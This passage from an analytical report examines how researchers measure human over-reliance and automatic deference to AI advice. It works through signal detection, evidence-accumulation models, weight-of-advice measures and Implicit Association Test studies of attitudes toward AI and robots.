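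The radiologist's example assumes that her errors and the software's are independent, but in practice they rarely are, since a faint tumour is hard for anyone to see. Suppose both are wrong on 15 scans in 100 instead of 5, with their individual accuracies unchanged. The software is then right in 67% of disagreements, so she has more reason to defer to it. But when they agree, they are right only 82% of the time instead of 92%, so agreement is a weaker reason to stop looking. The example also treats a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad. If she sees a tumour and the software doesn't, there is still a 43% chance under the original figures that it is there, which may be ample reason to order another scan.

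In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define a person's reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They define over-reliance as reliance above the level that a perfectly rational person with the same information would show. This is a better standard than the common definition of appropriate reliance as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which nobody could meet without already knowing the answers.

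In the example with clear and murky scans, the rational level is 63%, because 22 of the 35 disagreements in every 100 scans are over murky ones. A colleague of equal skill who gave way in 63% of disagreements chosen at random would get only 78% of the scans right. He would lose accuracy by accepting the advice in the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, but by this definition he would not be over-relying. When they reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions, they found that participants relied on the AI more than was rational, but that this lowered their performance much less than discrimination loss did. The second premise of the argument, that experts defer more than the evidence warrants, therefore needs more support than a count of the wrong answers they accepted.

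### When checking costs more than it saves

Even a reviewer who could find every error may be right not to look for them. Suppose an engineer and a coding agent have the same accuracy as the radiologist and her software, and both judge a change to be sound. The chance that it contains a bug is 5/65, or about 8%. A thorough check takes ten minutes and always finds the bug, while a missed bug takes an hour to repair later. On average, checking saves 0.077 × 60 = 4.6 minutes of repair, so it isn't worth the ten minutes it takes.

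The check is worth doing once a bug would lose more than 130 minutes, or 260 if the check finds only half of the bugs. People seem to make roughly this trade-off. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, cites evidence that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth much more to them, such as when it saves them from sending an unprofessional email to their boss rather than helping them rate the sentiment of a tweet.

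The engineer spends the ten minutes on the check, but a bug may mostly waste other people's time. If a bug wastes ten hours of the company's time and only one of those hours is his, skipping the check is rational for him but bad for the company. Reviewers could therefore defer far too much, from their employer's point of view, without doing so automatically.

### Effort, attention, anchoring and blame

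Four common causes of excessive deference can look like an automatic pull towards AI, and each includes cases that are hard to classify.

Saving effort starts as a choice. Suppose an engineer decides in January to skim an AI agent's code changes when they are shorter than twenty lines, because such changes can do little damage. By June he approves them without thinking, although his company has since given the agent access to its main database. If he stops skimming when someone points out the new risk, he was following an outdated policy. His deference has become automatic if he agrees that skimming is no longer safe but finds himself still doing it.

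Lapses of attention involve neither a policy nor an attitude, and their effect depends on the default. If approving takes one keystroke and rejecting requires a written comment, inattentive reviewers will mostly approve. If the system rejects anything that nobody approves, they will block good work instead. The cause is harder to identify when a radiologist overlooks a tumour in an area the software left unmarked. She may have been tired, or she may have looked less carefully because there was no mark. An experimenter could test this by having her read comparable scans without the software. If she misses just as many tumours, the software is not the cause.

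Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards the first number they saw. A reviewer who would have put a defendant's risk of re-arrest at 40% might answer 55% after seeing the software's estimate of 70%. Anchoring could explain that answer, but so could deference to the AI or a sensible decision to average the two estimates. Showing the number only after the reviewer has answered helps a little. One experiment on re-arrest found no clear difference in accuracy between doing this and showing the number at the start, though Guo and colleagues think the conclusion needs reconsidering. A more direct test would be to show reviewers a number they know is random.

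Fear of blame can make people follow advice that they think is wrong. Suppose a doctor would receive ten units of blame for wrongly overriding the software but only two for wrongly accepting its answer, since colleagues would have done the same. If she is 60% sure that her own answer is right, her expected blame is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for accepting the software's answer and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for overriding it. To minimize blame, she should override it only when she is more than 83% sure. Her deference is calculated, although to an observer it would look like the strong form of automation bias. A doctor who has worked under such rules for so long that she no longer thinks about blame is harder to classify. Asking for her opinion in private, where nobody could hold it against her, would at least show whether the software had changed her mind or only the answer she signs.

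### Four marks of automaticity

Psychologists now regard "automatic" as covering several properties. *The four horsemen of automaticity* (Bargh, 1994) separates four: awareness, intention, efficiency and control. A reviewer's deference to AI is outside awareness if the reviewer doesn't notice the advice, its influence, or both. It is unintended if it occurs without the aim of using the advice, efficient if it needs little attention, and hard to control if the reviewer tries to resist it and fails.

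These features need not occur together. An experienced driver changes gear with hardly any attention, but does so on purpose and can stop at will. In *Automaticity*, a review of the evidence, Moors (2015) recommends that researchers always specify which features they mean. She also treats the features as conditions under which a process occurs, so an experimenter can vary each one. She lists speed separately, but this report groups it with efficiency because both concern how little a process needs to run.

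| Observation | Mark it tests | If deference is automatic | If reliance is reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the label on identical advice, with both sources described as equally accurate | Unintended | Reviewers follow the advice more often when its label is "AI" | The label makes no difference |
| Pay reviewers to resist wrong advice | Hard to control | They still follow it in cases they can solve alone | They follow it less |
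| Have reviewers remember a long number while they judge | Efficient | The pull stays as strong | Case-by-case weighing deteriorates |
| Shorten or lengthen the time allowed | Efficient | The pull is strongest in quick answers and fades with time | Extra time matters only if it brings new evidence or better weighing |
| Ask for reasons | Outside awareness | The reasons do not predict which advice they follow next | The stated rule predicts later choices |

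Each test can mislead. Relying on the AI is sensible when time is short, so greater deference under a deadline could be either automatic or reasoned. A reviewer who chose a simple rule, such as "take the software's answer on murky scans", may keep following it under mental load because it needs little attention. Asking reviewers for their reasons may prompt them to think harder than usual or to invent a respectable explanation afterwards.

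Incentives provide the best evidence, but only when reviewers can find the right answer and are trying to. A bonus won't help a radiologist see a tumour that is invisible to her. On Moors's account, controlling a process requires a goal, the desired outcome, and a causal link from the goal to the outcome. Someone who lacks the goal doesn't control the process, but that doesn't show they would have failed if they had tried. Anthropic's testers, for example, may never have tried to resist approving the dangerous command.

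The label test bears most directly on the fourth premise. Its results would be ambiguous without the statement about equal accuracy, because a reviewer who believes that AI reads scans better than people do has a good reason to respond to the label.

### Measuring changes of mind

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's. It can be high even when the AI has no influence. The radiologist and her software would agree on 65% of scans even if she never saw its answers. The switch fraction avoids this problem by counting only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of these cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer. If the radiologist switched to the software's answer in 21 of 35 disagreements, her switch fraction would be 60%.

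For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A doctor who puts the chance of cancer at 40%, receives advice of 80% and settles on 60% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it completely. The measure is misleading when the first estimate is close to the advice. Someone who moves from 40% to 45% after advice of 42% gets a weight of 2.5, even though the estimate changed by only five percentage points.

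*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes that the switch fraction and weight of advice describe how people rely on AI, but do not establish whether they should. The right weight depends on how accurate the person and the AI each are. If a doctor's estimate and the software's are both unbiased with independent errors, and the doctor's errors have twice the spread, the best weight on the software's estimate is 2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8. A weight of 0.5 would then be too low, even for a doctor who had good reason to doubt the software.

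Schemmer and colleagues introduced a pair of measures that take account of who was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's initial errors that the person corrects after receiving right advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that the person keeps after receiving wrong advice:

relative AI reliance = errors corrected after right advice / all initial errors followed by right advice

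relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice / all initially right answers followed by wrong advice.

In the radiologist's 100 scans, the first denominator is 20 and the second is 15. If she corrects 8 of the 20 errors (40%) and keeps 12 of the 15 right answers (80%), those percentages are her two scores. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) report in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* that dermatologists corrected 139 of 1,384 errors (10%) and kept 487 of 569 right answers (86%).

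Schemmer and colleagues call 100% on both measures a theoretical goal, and the example shows why. If the radiologist has no idea which of her impressions to doubt, her best policy is to defer to the AI every time. This policy scores 100% for AI reliance and 0% for self-reliance, but no other policy available to her gets more scans right. If she can tell clear scans from murky ones, her best policy scores 80% for AI reliance and 60% for self-reliance.

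Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI initially agree. This is a strength, because an error the person had already made before seeing the AI's answer is not evidence of the AI's influence. Raees and Papangelis note that the older scoring method counts these shared errors as over-reliance. But people also change some answers when they look again without advice, so a comparison group should answer twice unaided.

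A more basic limitation is that experimenters can record a change of mind only if they make people form a view before seeing the AI's answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a two-step procedure of this kind. Reviewers at work often see the AI's output first, and some may never form a view of their own. The two-step procedure prevents that sort of deference. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, partly avoided the problem by having participants classify the same images without advice in a separate session at least a day earlier.

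### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily the person gives one of the answers. Take the share of scans with a tumour that the radiologist calls positive (the hit rate, H) and the share without one that she also calls positive (the false-alarm rate, F). The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, with z(0.5) = 0. Then

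sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

Higher sensitivity means better discrimination. A criterion of zero favours neither answer, and a negative one means she calls scans positive more readily. Working alone, with 75% hits and 25% false alarms, she has a sensitivity of 1.35 and a criterion of 0. If she has 88% hits and 43% false alarms on the scans that the software has marked as tumours, her sensitivity there is still 1.35, but her criterion is −0.50. She distinguishes tumours just as well as when she works alone, but needs less evidence to call a scan positive.

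The rise in false alarms from 25% to 43% looks like over-reliance. But a mark from software that is right 80% of the time raises the probability of a tumour from 50% to 80%, so she ought to need less evidence. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best criterion is

ln(0.2 / 0.8) / 1.35 = −1.03.

The reviewer has shifted her criterion only about half as far as she should. At the best criterion, she would accept 64% of the software's false alarms and still be right more often overall. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) reports that operators in earlier research also generally shifted their criterion towards the aid's diagnosis by less than the optimal amount. A shift in criterion is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer is deferring automatically.

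A fall in sensitivity is more informative. If the radiologist began repeating the software's answer without looking at the scans, she would call nearly all the marked ones positive, with or without a tumour, and her sensitivity on them would drop towards zero. This would show that she was no longer using the images, but not why, since someone deliberately saving effort would produce the same numbers.

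### Evidence-accumulation models

The measures described so far use only people's answers, while evidence-accumulation models also use the time each answer takes. These models assume that evidence for each possible answer builds up until the total for one answer reaches a threshold and triggers the response. According to *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling* (Boag, 2025), they let researchers measure processes that ordinary analyses of response times and error rates confound.

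Say that an air traffic controller needs 100 units of evidence to decide whether two aircraft will come too close. Evidence for "conflict" builds at 50 units a second and would reach the threshold in 2 seconds. Evidence for "no conflict" builds at 40 and would take 2.5. Advice of "conflict" could affect this race in several ways:

- It could give "conflict" a head start of 30 units, so that it finishes in 1.4 seconds.
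- It could raise the rate for "conflict" to 70 units a second, with almost the same finishing time.
- It could cut the rate for "no conflict" to 20, which leaves the winner's time at 2 seconds but makes an upset much less likely.
- It could lower the threshold for "conflict", so that less evidence is enough.

A head start mostly affects quick decisions, while a change in rate also affects slow ones. With enough decisions, researchers can therefore often use the pattern of fast and slow responses to distinguish the two, even when average response times are similar.

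Strickland and colleagues used this approach with 24 participants, mostly students, who each made 2,400 judgements about pairs of aircraft, half of them with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Participants were 94% accurate when the aid was right and 73% accurate when it was wrong. In the model, the advice worked mainly by slowing the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer. Slowing one answer cannot trigger the other, so participants still needed information from the display to respond, and wrong advice influenced them without their handing the decision over to the aid. However, the scoring penalised them nine times as heavily for wrongly accepting advice as for wrongly rejecting it, and people with weaker incentives might behave differently. A related study, *Automated decision aids*, found that an aid with 75% reliability influenced people less than one with 95%. Reasoned reliance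 would produce this difference, but a well-trained habit might too.

van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, combined a model of this type with the label test. Lay participants judged whether X-rays showed fractures and saw advice that supposedly came from either an AI or other people. The label did not affect how often they agreed, but they took about 90 milliseconds longer over advice labelled "AI". The model attributed the delay to a higher threshold, meaning more caution, and found no difference in starting preference or in the rate at which evidence built up. In this group, at least, the label produced hesitation and not a pull towards AI.

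No single parameter measures automatic trust. A head start can come from habit or from a deliberate expectation that the aid is usually right. In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) had students choose between AI and human advisers in hypothetical situations and found that, on factual questions, evidence built up quickly in favour of AI. They suggest the students deferred without enough scrutiny. But the students may equally have had good reasons to think a chatbot would know the facts, which would have made the choice easy and also caused evidence to build up quickly.

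These models also need hundreds of short, similar decisions from each person, so they suit fracture detection much better than reviewing long pull requests, which might take an hour each and come up only twice a day.

### Separating a pull from a policy

No score on any of these measures can by itself show that deference is automatic. An agreement fraction of 97%, a weight of advice of 0.5 or a criterion of −0.50 could each result from a habit or from a sensible rule. To tell which, an experimenter has to remove the reasons for following the advice and measure how much it still influences decisions.

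Suppose radiologists who estimate the chance of cancer give the software's estimates an average weight of 0.5. The experimenter then shuffles the software's estimates among the patients, tells the radiologists so, and pays them for accuracy. The advice is now practically useless, so radiologists who rely on it for sound reasons should give it a weight close to zero. If the weight drops only to 0.15, most of the original influence depended on reasons, but some of it persists even though the radiologists know the advice is useless and want to be accurate.

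That remainder might be ordinary anchoring. To test this, the experimenter could show another group the same numbers but describe them as the output of a random number generator. If this group also gave the numbers a weight of 0.15, the effect would have nothing to do with AI. If it gave them a weight of 0.05, the other 0.10 would depend on the numbers being attributed to the software. The experimenter would still have to ask the radiologists whether they believed that the estimates had been shuffled, because anyone who doubted it might have kept using them on purpose.

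## Implicit tests of attitudes toward machines

An experiment with shuffled estimates can show that useless advice still influences radiologists, but not whether they have a favourable attitude towards the software. Implicit tests instead measure a person's automatic reaction to AI, or to machines in general, without asking them to read a scan or approve code. If the fourth premise of the argument is right and sceptical reviewers have a stored attitude of trust, they should react favourably to AI on such a test while still saying that they doubt it. In most results so far, however, people react less favourably to machines than to humans, even when they say they think well of AI.

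### How the Implicit Association Test works

The psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998. Participants press a left or right key to sort pictures and words into categories as fast as they can, rather than stating their opinions. A version about AI might use pictures of driverless cars and human drivers, and words such as "lovely" and "nasty".

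Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, set out the standard sequence of seven blocks. For AI, it would look like this:

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | AI | Humans |
| 2 | 20 | Bad words | Good words |
| 3 | 20 | AI and bad words | Humans and good words |
| 4 | 40 | AI and bad words | Humans and good words |
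| 5 | 20 | Humans | AI |
| 6 | 20 | Humans and bad words | AI and good words |
| 7 | 40 | Humans and bad words | AI and good words |

Blocks 1, 2 and 5 only teach people the keys. The result depends on how fast people sort in the other blocks, where AI shares a key with bad words (blocks 3 and 4) and then with good words (blocks 6 and 7). Using one key for two things is easier if they already go together in a person's mind. For example, most people sort faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. Someone who is faster when AI shares a key with "lovely" than with "nasty" presumably has more favourable associations with AI than with humans. Half of the participants get the pairings in the opposite order, because practice at the first pairing interferes with the second.

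*Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021), whose lead author invented the test, recommends using "implicit" to mean only that a test measures an attitude indirectly. A participant may be fully aware of the attitude, although the word suggests that it is unconscious.

### From response times to a D score

Researchers usually convert the response times into a score called D. Suppose an engineer who says he distrusts AI takes the test. When AI and bad words share a key, he averages 900 milliseconds in the practice block (block 3) and 800 in the main block (block 4). When AI and good words share a key, he averages 820 in the practice block (block 6) and 680 in the main block (block 7).

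The scorer subtracts the first pairing from the second, separately for the practice and main blocks. Each difference is then divided by the standard deviation of all his times in those two blocks, which measures how much they vary. If the standard deviations are 400 and 300 milliseconds, then

practice blocks: (820 − 900) / 400 = −0.20

main blocks: (680 − 800) / 300 = −0.40

D = (−0.20 − 0.40) / 2 = −0.30.

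With the subtraction in this order, a negative score means he associates good things more readily with AI than with humans. Fietta, Zecchinato and colleagues (2022) treat scores between −0.2 and 0.2 as neutral in *Dissociation between Users' Explicit and Implicit Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*, so they would classify him as automatically preferring AI. He would be the kind of reviewer the fourth premise describes. A score of +0.30 would instead match what he says.

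The standard deviation matters because people who are slow at everything tend to show a bigger difference between the pairings, whatever their attitudes. On four tests taken by visitors to a public website, Greenwald and colleagues found that scores from older methods correlated with slowness at between 0.16 and 0.30 on average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With D, the correlation was below 0.05. D also takes mistakes into account, in one version by replacing the time for a wrong answer with the person's average for correct answers in that block plus 600 milliseconds. The scorer drops responses that took over ten seconds, and excludes people who gave more than a tenth of their answers in under 300 milliseconds, since they were probably pressing keys at random.

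Because D always compares reactions to AI with reactions to people, the engineer's −0.30 could come from a favorable reaction to AI, an unfavorable reaction to people, or some of each.

### Misattributed feelings, eye movements and sweat

The affect misattribution procedure avoids the comparison with humans. Participants see a picture, such as one of a robot, for less than a tenth of a second, and then a Chinese character they cannot read. The experimenter asks whether the character is more or less pleasant than average and tells them to ignore the picture, which they usually can't do completely. If they call 60% of characters pleasant after pictures of AI but only 50% after a plain grey square, they have apparently mistaken some of their feeling about AI for a feeling about the characters.

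Eye movements and bodily signals don't reveal whether a person associates AI with good or bad things, so they provide a different kind of evidence. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews how researchers use them. Eye trackers record how often and for how long people look at the part of a display that shows the automation's work. More looking usually indicates less trust, but only when trust is relevant. A radiologist who barely glances at an area that the software left unmarked may trust the software or may be tired, so her eye movements are better evidence of whether she checked the area than of her attitude.

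Skin conductance is harder still to interpret because sweat increases with stress, heavy workload and excitement. A rise might mean that the reviewer distrusts the software or that the case is difficult. Heart rate has the same problem, and the evidence that it tracks trust in automation is mixed. Brain recordings can detect surprise when a machine makes an error, which could reveal that a reviewer had expected it to be right, but Kohn and colleagues consider these methods exploratory. They recommend eye tracking as a supplement to observing what people do, and advise against relying mainly on sweat or heart rate.

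### How automatic and stated evaluations can part

The associative-propositional evaluation model may explain how the engineer could react well to AI and still speak badly of it. Gawronski and Bodenhausen distinguish two ways of learning in *Evaluative Conditioning from the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model*. In associative learning, things that repeatedly occur together become linked in memory, however they are related. In propositional learning, a person takes in how they are related and judges whether this is true. Someone who often sees aspirin mentioned alongside headaches may link the two and so react slightly negatively to aspirin, even while knowing that it relieves them.

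Seeing something activates whatever people have linked to it, true or false, and this produces a quick positive or negative reaction. Gawronski and Bodenhausen think the Implicit Association Test captures such reactions. When people consider their opinion, they treat the reaction as valid unless it conflicts with something else they believe. If it does, they may reject it and state a different opinion.

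Under the model, stated and implicit attitudes are therefore most likely to differ in people whose beliefs give them a reason to reject their reactions. This may be why the two agree much more closely on some topics than others. In the website data, the correlation was about 0.78 for the candidates in the 2000 US presidential election but only about 0.17 for young versus old people. Many people would reject a quick preference for the young, but few voters see anything wrong with quickly favoring their own candidate.

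Expert reviewers could easily be in the second position. An engineer who has seen an AI agent's code pass its tests thousands of times may have formed a favourable link but reject that reaction when asked for an opinion, because he has read about the agent's failures. The model also allows the opposite split, and only data can show which is more common. Films about murderous computers could leave a negative link in someone who sincerely believes that AI is useful. Even a headline such as "AI prevents fatal errors" could contribute to that link, because it puts AI next to "fatal errors".

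Gawronski and Bodenhausen think that a single network in memory holds everything a person has learned, whether through automatic association or accepted propositions, with no separate store for unconscious attitudes. Some psychologists, including Jan De Houwer, deny that links form automatically. They argue that repeated pairings change people's reactions only through propositions that people have considered and judged true. This view resembles Mandelbaum's objection to alief. If De Houwer is right, a sceptic who reacts well to AI has at some point accepted a favourable claim about it.

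### From an implicit attitude to trust

The claim that implicit attitudes towards automation shape people's trust in it goes back to Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013, *Human Factors*). It is a much weaker claim than that sceptics secretly trust machines, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose two radiologists give identical answers to a questionnaire about automation, but one has a D score of +0.3 and the other +0.6. Both scores indicate a more favourable reaction to humans than to machines, but the first radiologist's preference is weaker. If implicit attitudes shape trust, she should come to trust the same new software more than her colleague does, and her D score should help to predict this even after researchers account for her questionnaire answers. Implicit attitudes could therefore shape trust across a whole hospital in which nobody had any hidden trust in AI.

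The claim is also about trust, not reliance. To connect a D score to bad approvals, researchers would have to give reviewers the test and then see which of them accepted the software's mistakes.

### A test of 829 people's attitudes to AI

Fietta and colleagues compared people's stated and implicit attitudes to AI. Between 29 December 2020 and 6 January 2021, they recruited 1,139 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them ten US cents each. They excluded 121 who did only the Implicit Association Test, 50 who failed attention checks, and 139 who seemed to have pressed keys at random. This left 829 people with an average age of 35.

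The IAT used five pairs of pictures, each showing a human and an AI system doing a similar job: a delivery boy and a delivery drone, a human driver and a driverless car, a soldier and a war drone, a human operator and a voice assistant, and a production line with and without human workers. Fietta and colleagues calculated D from the two main blocks only. They took participants' stated attitude from one item on a questionnaire, "Which is your opinion about Artificial Intelligence?", which had five possible answers from very negative to very positive.

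About 70% gave a positive opinion of AI and about 6% a negative one. On the IAT, 77% scored as negative, 17% as neutral and 6% as positive. The next table combines the two results. Fietta and colleagues give six of the nine combinations, and the other three (38, 26 and 42) can be calculated from the totals.

| Stated opinion of AI | Implicitly negative | Implicitly neutral | Implicitly positive | Total |
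|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 439 | 107 | 38 | 584 |
| Neutral | 158 | 26 | 10 | 194 |
| Negative | 42 | 6 | 3 | 51 |
| Total | 639 | 139 | 51 | 829 |

Of the 51 participants who stated a negative opinion of AI, 42 also had a negative implicit score and only three had a positive one. More than half of all participants stated a good opinion of AI but had a negative implicit score. The study therefore does not support the thesis that sceptics have a hidden trust in AI, since stated and implicit attitudes mostly differed in the opposite direction.

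The three sceptics who scored as implicitly positive may be a coincidence. Of all 829 participants, 51 (about 6%) scored as implicitly positive, so if stated opinions were unrelated to implicit scores, about three of the 51 sceptics would too (51 × 51 / 829 = 3.1). The same calculation predicts 450 people with a good opinion of AI and a negative implicit score, close to the 439 in the table. Fietta and colleagues emphasise that 87% of participants showed a discrepancy between the two measures. Two unrelated measures would produce a figure about that high if most people approve of AI on one and most prefer humans on the other.

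Participants' answers to the direct question and their IAT scores may be nearly unrelated because the two measures covered different things. The question was about AI in general, while the IAT compared AI with people and included a weapon. Someone can think AI is good and still prefer a delivery boy to a drone without contradiction. Fietta and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that later studies ask people directly how good it is to use AI instead of humans for each job, and include AI that helps people as well as AI that replaces them.

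The participants also included 216 people who said they worked in AI. They were more positive about AI than the other participants on both measures, although occupation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in implicit scores and 2% in stated opinions. If experts implicitly trusted AI while saying they doubted it, they should have been more positive than the others on the IAT but more negative in their stated opinions.

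Fietta and colleagues also report that the gap between the two measures was larger for people who worked in AI, but this is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The AI workers were more positive than people with jobs outside AI by about the same margin on each measure, so the gap should have been about the same for both groups. If the researchers compared D with the stated opinion without first reversing D, a false difference would appear, because a high D score means a negative attitude. The correlations they report with gender and education fit this explanation but don't prove it.

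The AI workers are a poor substitute for expert reviewers. The description could cover anyone from a machine-learning researcher to a person who labels photographs, and people who work in AI may not check its output. They took part almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, so few can have had much practice judging fluent text from a language model.

If the negative scores did reflect a real aversion, reviewers should be too reluctant to accept AI output. In the X-ray experiment by van Maanen and colleagues, people took 90 milliseconds longer over advice labelled "AI", which would fit with that reluctance, although the label did not change how often they agreed with the advice. But a reviewer who likes people better than machines may still approve a machine's work without checking it. Words such as "lovely" and "nasty" measure liking rather than trust, which Lee and See define as an expectation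 that the system will help.

### Robots, avatars and automated systems

Most other implicit tests of attitudes towards machines have concerned robots. *Implicit Attitudes Toward Robots* (Sanders, Schafer and colleagues, 2016) used an IAT to compare attitudes to humans and robots. According to *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022), participants in that study had more favourable automatic associations with humans, and their implicit scores did not correlate with what they said about robots. A poster, *Implicit Vs Explicit Measures of Trust in Human Robot Interaction* (Koch, 2017), reports a weak negative relationship between implicit and explicit measures among 53 participants. With so few people, any correlation weaker than about 0.27 could easily be due to chance.

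*Do You Know if You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment focused more directly on trust. Participants first took an IAT about trusting humans and robots, which showed reservations about trusting a robot over a human. They then completed three trials with robots that differed in appearance and could behave reliably or unreliably, and chose a robot for a fourth. Their answers to trust questionnaires depended on how reliable the robot had been, so their stated trust responded to evidence. Because the IAT came before the trials, the experiment can't show whether their automatic reservations would have responded too.

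Implicit and explicit measures of trust can also vary with different things. In *Generalised anxiety disorder and depression on implicit and explicit trust tendencies*, 184 British university students took an IAT about automated systems and humans and answered a survey about how much they generally trusted automation. Anxiety and depression together were related to the survey answers but made little or no difference to the IAT scores. For example, among students without depression, those with an anxiety disorder reported more trust in automation than those without one. This suggests that the survey and the IAT measured different attitudes, but it does not show which would better predict how a student used a machine.

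Diana and colleagues give the most detailed figures. In two online experiments, 158 Dutch and 162 Japanese participants filled in a questionnaire about negative attitudes towards robots and took two IATs, one comparing humans with robots and the other with computer-generated avatars. The human faces came from the participants' own country in the first experiment and from the other country in the second, to check whether people just preferred familiar faces. The change made almost no difference. The average D score for robots was 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second, and for avatars it was 0.31 and 0.32. All four scores reflect a mild preference for humans.

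Dutch participants gave more negative answers than Japanese participants on some parts of the questionnaire, but not on the same part in each experiment. Implicit scores did not differ significantly between the two nationalities. Diana and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study by MacDorman and colleagues, in which Japanese participants reported warmer feelings towards robots than Americans did, but both groups had a similar implicit preference for humans.

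Dutch participants with more negative stated attitudes to robots also tended to have a stronger implicit preference for humans, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31. Among Japanese participants, the correlations were close to zero. This difference would be odd if the IAT simply measured what people really think. The Japanese participants may have been less willing to voice their reactions, or the questionnaire may have worked less well for them. A weak correlation between stated and implicit attitudes doesn't by itself show in which direction a particular person's attitudes differ.

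*Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025) applies the method in a setting where operators may have to decide very quickly, as the Patriot crews did. But most reviewers of AI output see a paragraph, a block of code or a mark on a scan, rather than a robot with a body and often a face. A preference for human faces over robots may be unrelated to how they react to such output.

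### Language models and expert reviewers

Implicit tests of people's attitudes towards language models are hard to find. Recent studies described as implicit tests often test the models themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), for instance, 24 language models sorted 32 positive and negative words into "self-interest" and "other-interest". Language models have no meaningful response times, so the researchers measured how often each model chose each category, and they caution that the results reflect explicit associations between words. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) raises a similar doubt about a word-association test for language models. A person taking that test would have to report the associations deliberately, so the test may be indirect without measuring anything automatic.

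Research on people's trust in language models has relied on self-report. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, developed a questionnaire and found that people who had never used a language model reported less trust than people who had. Experience may create favourable associations, but it could also be that people learn the models are useful, or that trusting people are more willing to try them.

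A standard IAT for language models would be awkward to design. Greenwald and colleagues advise using familiar categories and items that are easy to sort, because people sort unfamiliar things slowly, which can look like dislike. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a language model or a colleague wrote a paragraph. Researchers could use product names and logos instead, but the scores might then reflect what people think of OpenAI or Google. It might work better to show the same paragraph under the labels "AI" and "colleague", and to use words such as "reliable" and "faulty" in place of "lovely" and "nasty".

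A test for hidden trust would also need enough sceptics. Only one in sixteen of Fietta and colleagues' participants stated a negative opinion of AI, too few to reveal much about people who doubt it. In the Stack Overflow survey, 46% of developers said they distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, so a sample of 400 developers might include about 180 sceptics. If those sceptics associated "reliable" with AI more readily than with a colleague, their results would be the first in this line of research to point towards hidden trust.

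## Whether implicit tests can show a split between stated and automatic trust

Consider again the engineer with a D score of −0.30. He says he distrusts AI, but his score suggests that he automatically prefers it to people. It is tempting to conclude that he has two attitudes, one that he states and one that he doesn't. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. His two scores differ by more than measurement error.
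2. His implicit score reflects an attitude towards AI and not some quirk of the test.
3. That attitude is separate from the one he states.
4. It affects what he does when he reviews AI output.

Psychologists have disputed all four for about two decades, mostly for tests of racial attitudes, but the same problems arise with AI.

### Measurement error

If the engineer took the test again tomorrow, he would get a somewhat different score. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people, so it ranges from 0 to 1. When researchers compare two unreliable tests, they find a weaker correlation than the true one. If the errors in the two tests are independent,

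observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Suppose engineers' automatic and stated trust in AI correlate at 0.6, and the IAT has a reliability of 0.5 and the questionnaire 0.7. Researchers would observe a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.35, and might report that the two kinds of trust are only loosely connected when the real connection is fairly strong. Nosek, in *Moderators of the Relationship Between Implicit and Explicit Evaluation*, found an average correlation of 0.36 between implicit and stated preferences across 57 pairs of things. With the same reliabilities, the true correlation would be about 0.6.

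Noise can also produce conflicting scores in people who have only one attitude. If the IAT and the questionnaire measured exactly the same thing, they would still correlate at only 0.59 in this example. About 30% of the engineers would score above average on one and below average on the other, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. A count of people whose scores conflict is therefore weak evidence of a split.

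The traditional way to express the uncertainty in one person's score is

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability).

With a standard deviation of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.5, the 95% interval extends 0.55 on either side of a D score. This formula assumes that everyone's score is equally precise. In *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, Cummins and Hussey (2025) avoided that assumption by repeatedly resampling each person's responses. Their intervals were somewhat narrower, but a score of 0 on a race IAT was still compatible with anything from −0.38 to 0.38. If a test about AI were equally precise, the engineer's interval would run from roughly −0.64 to 0.04, which includes 0, so he may have no automatic preference.

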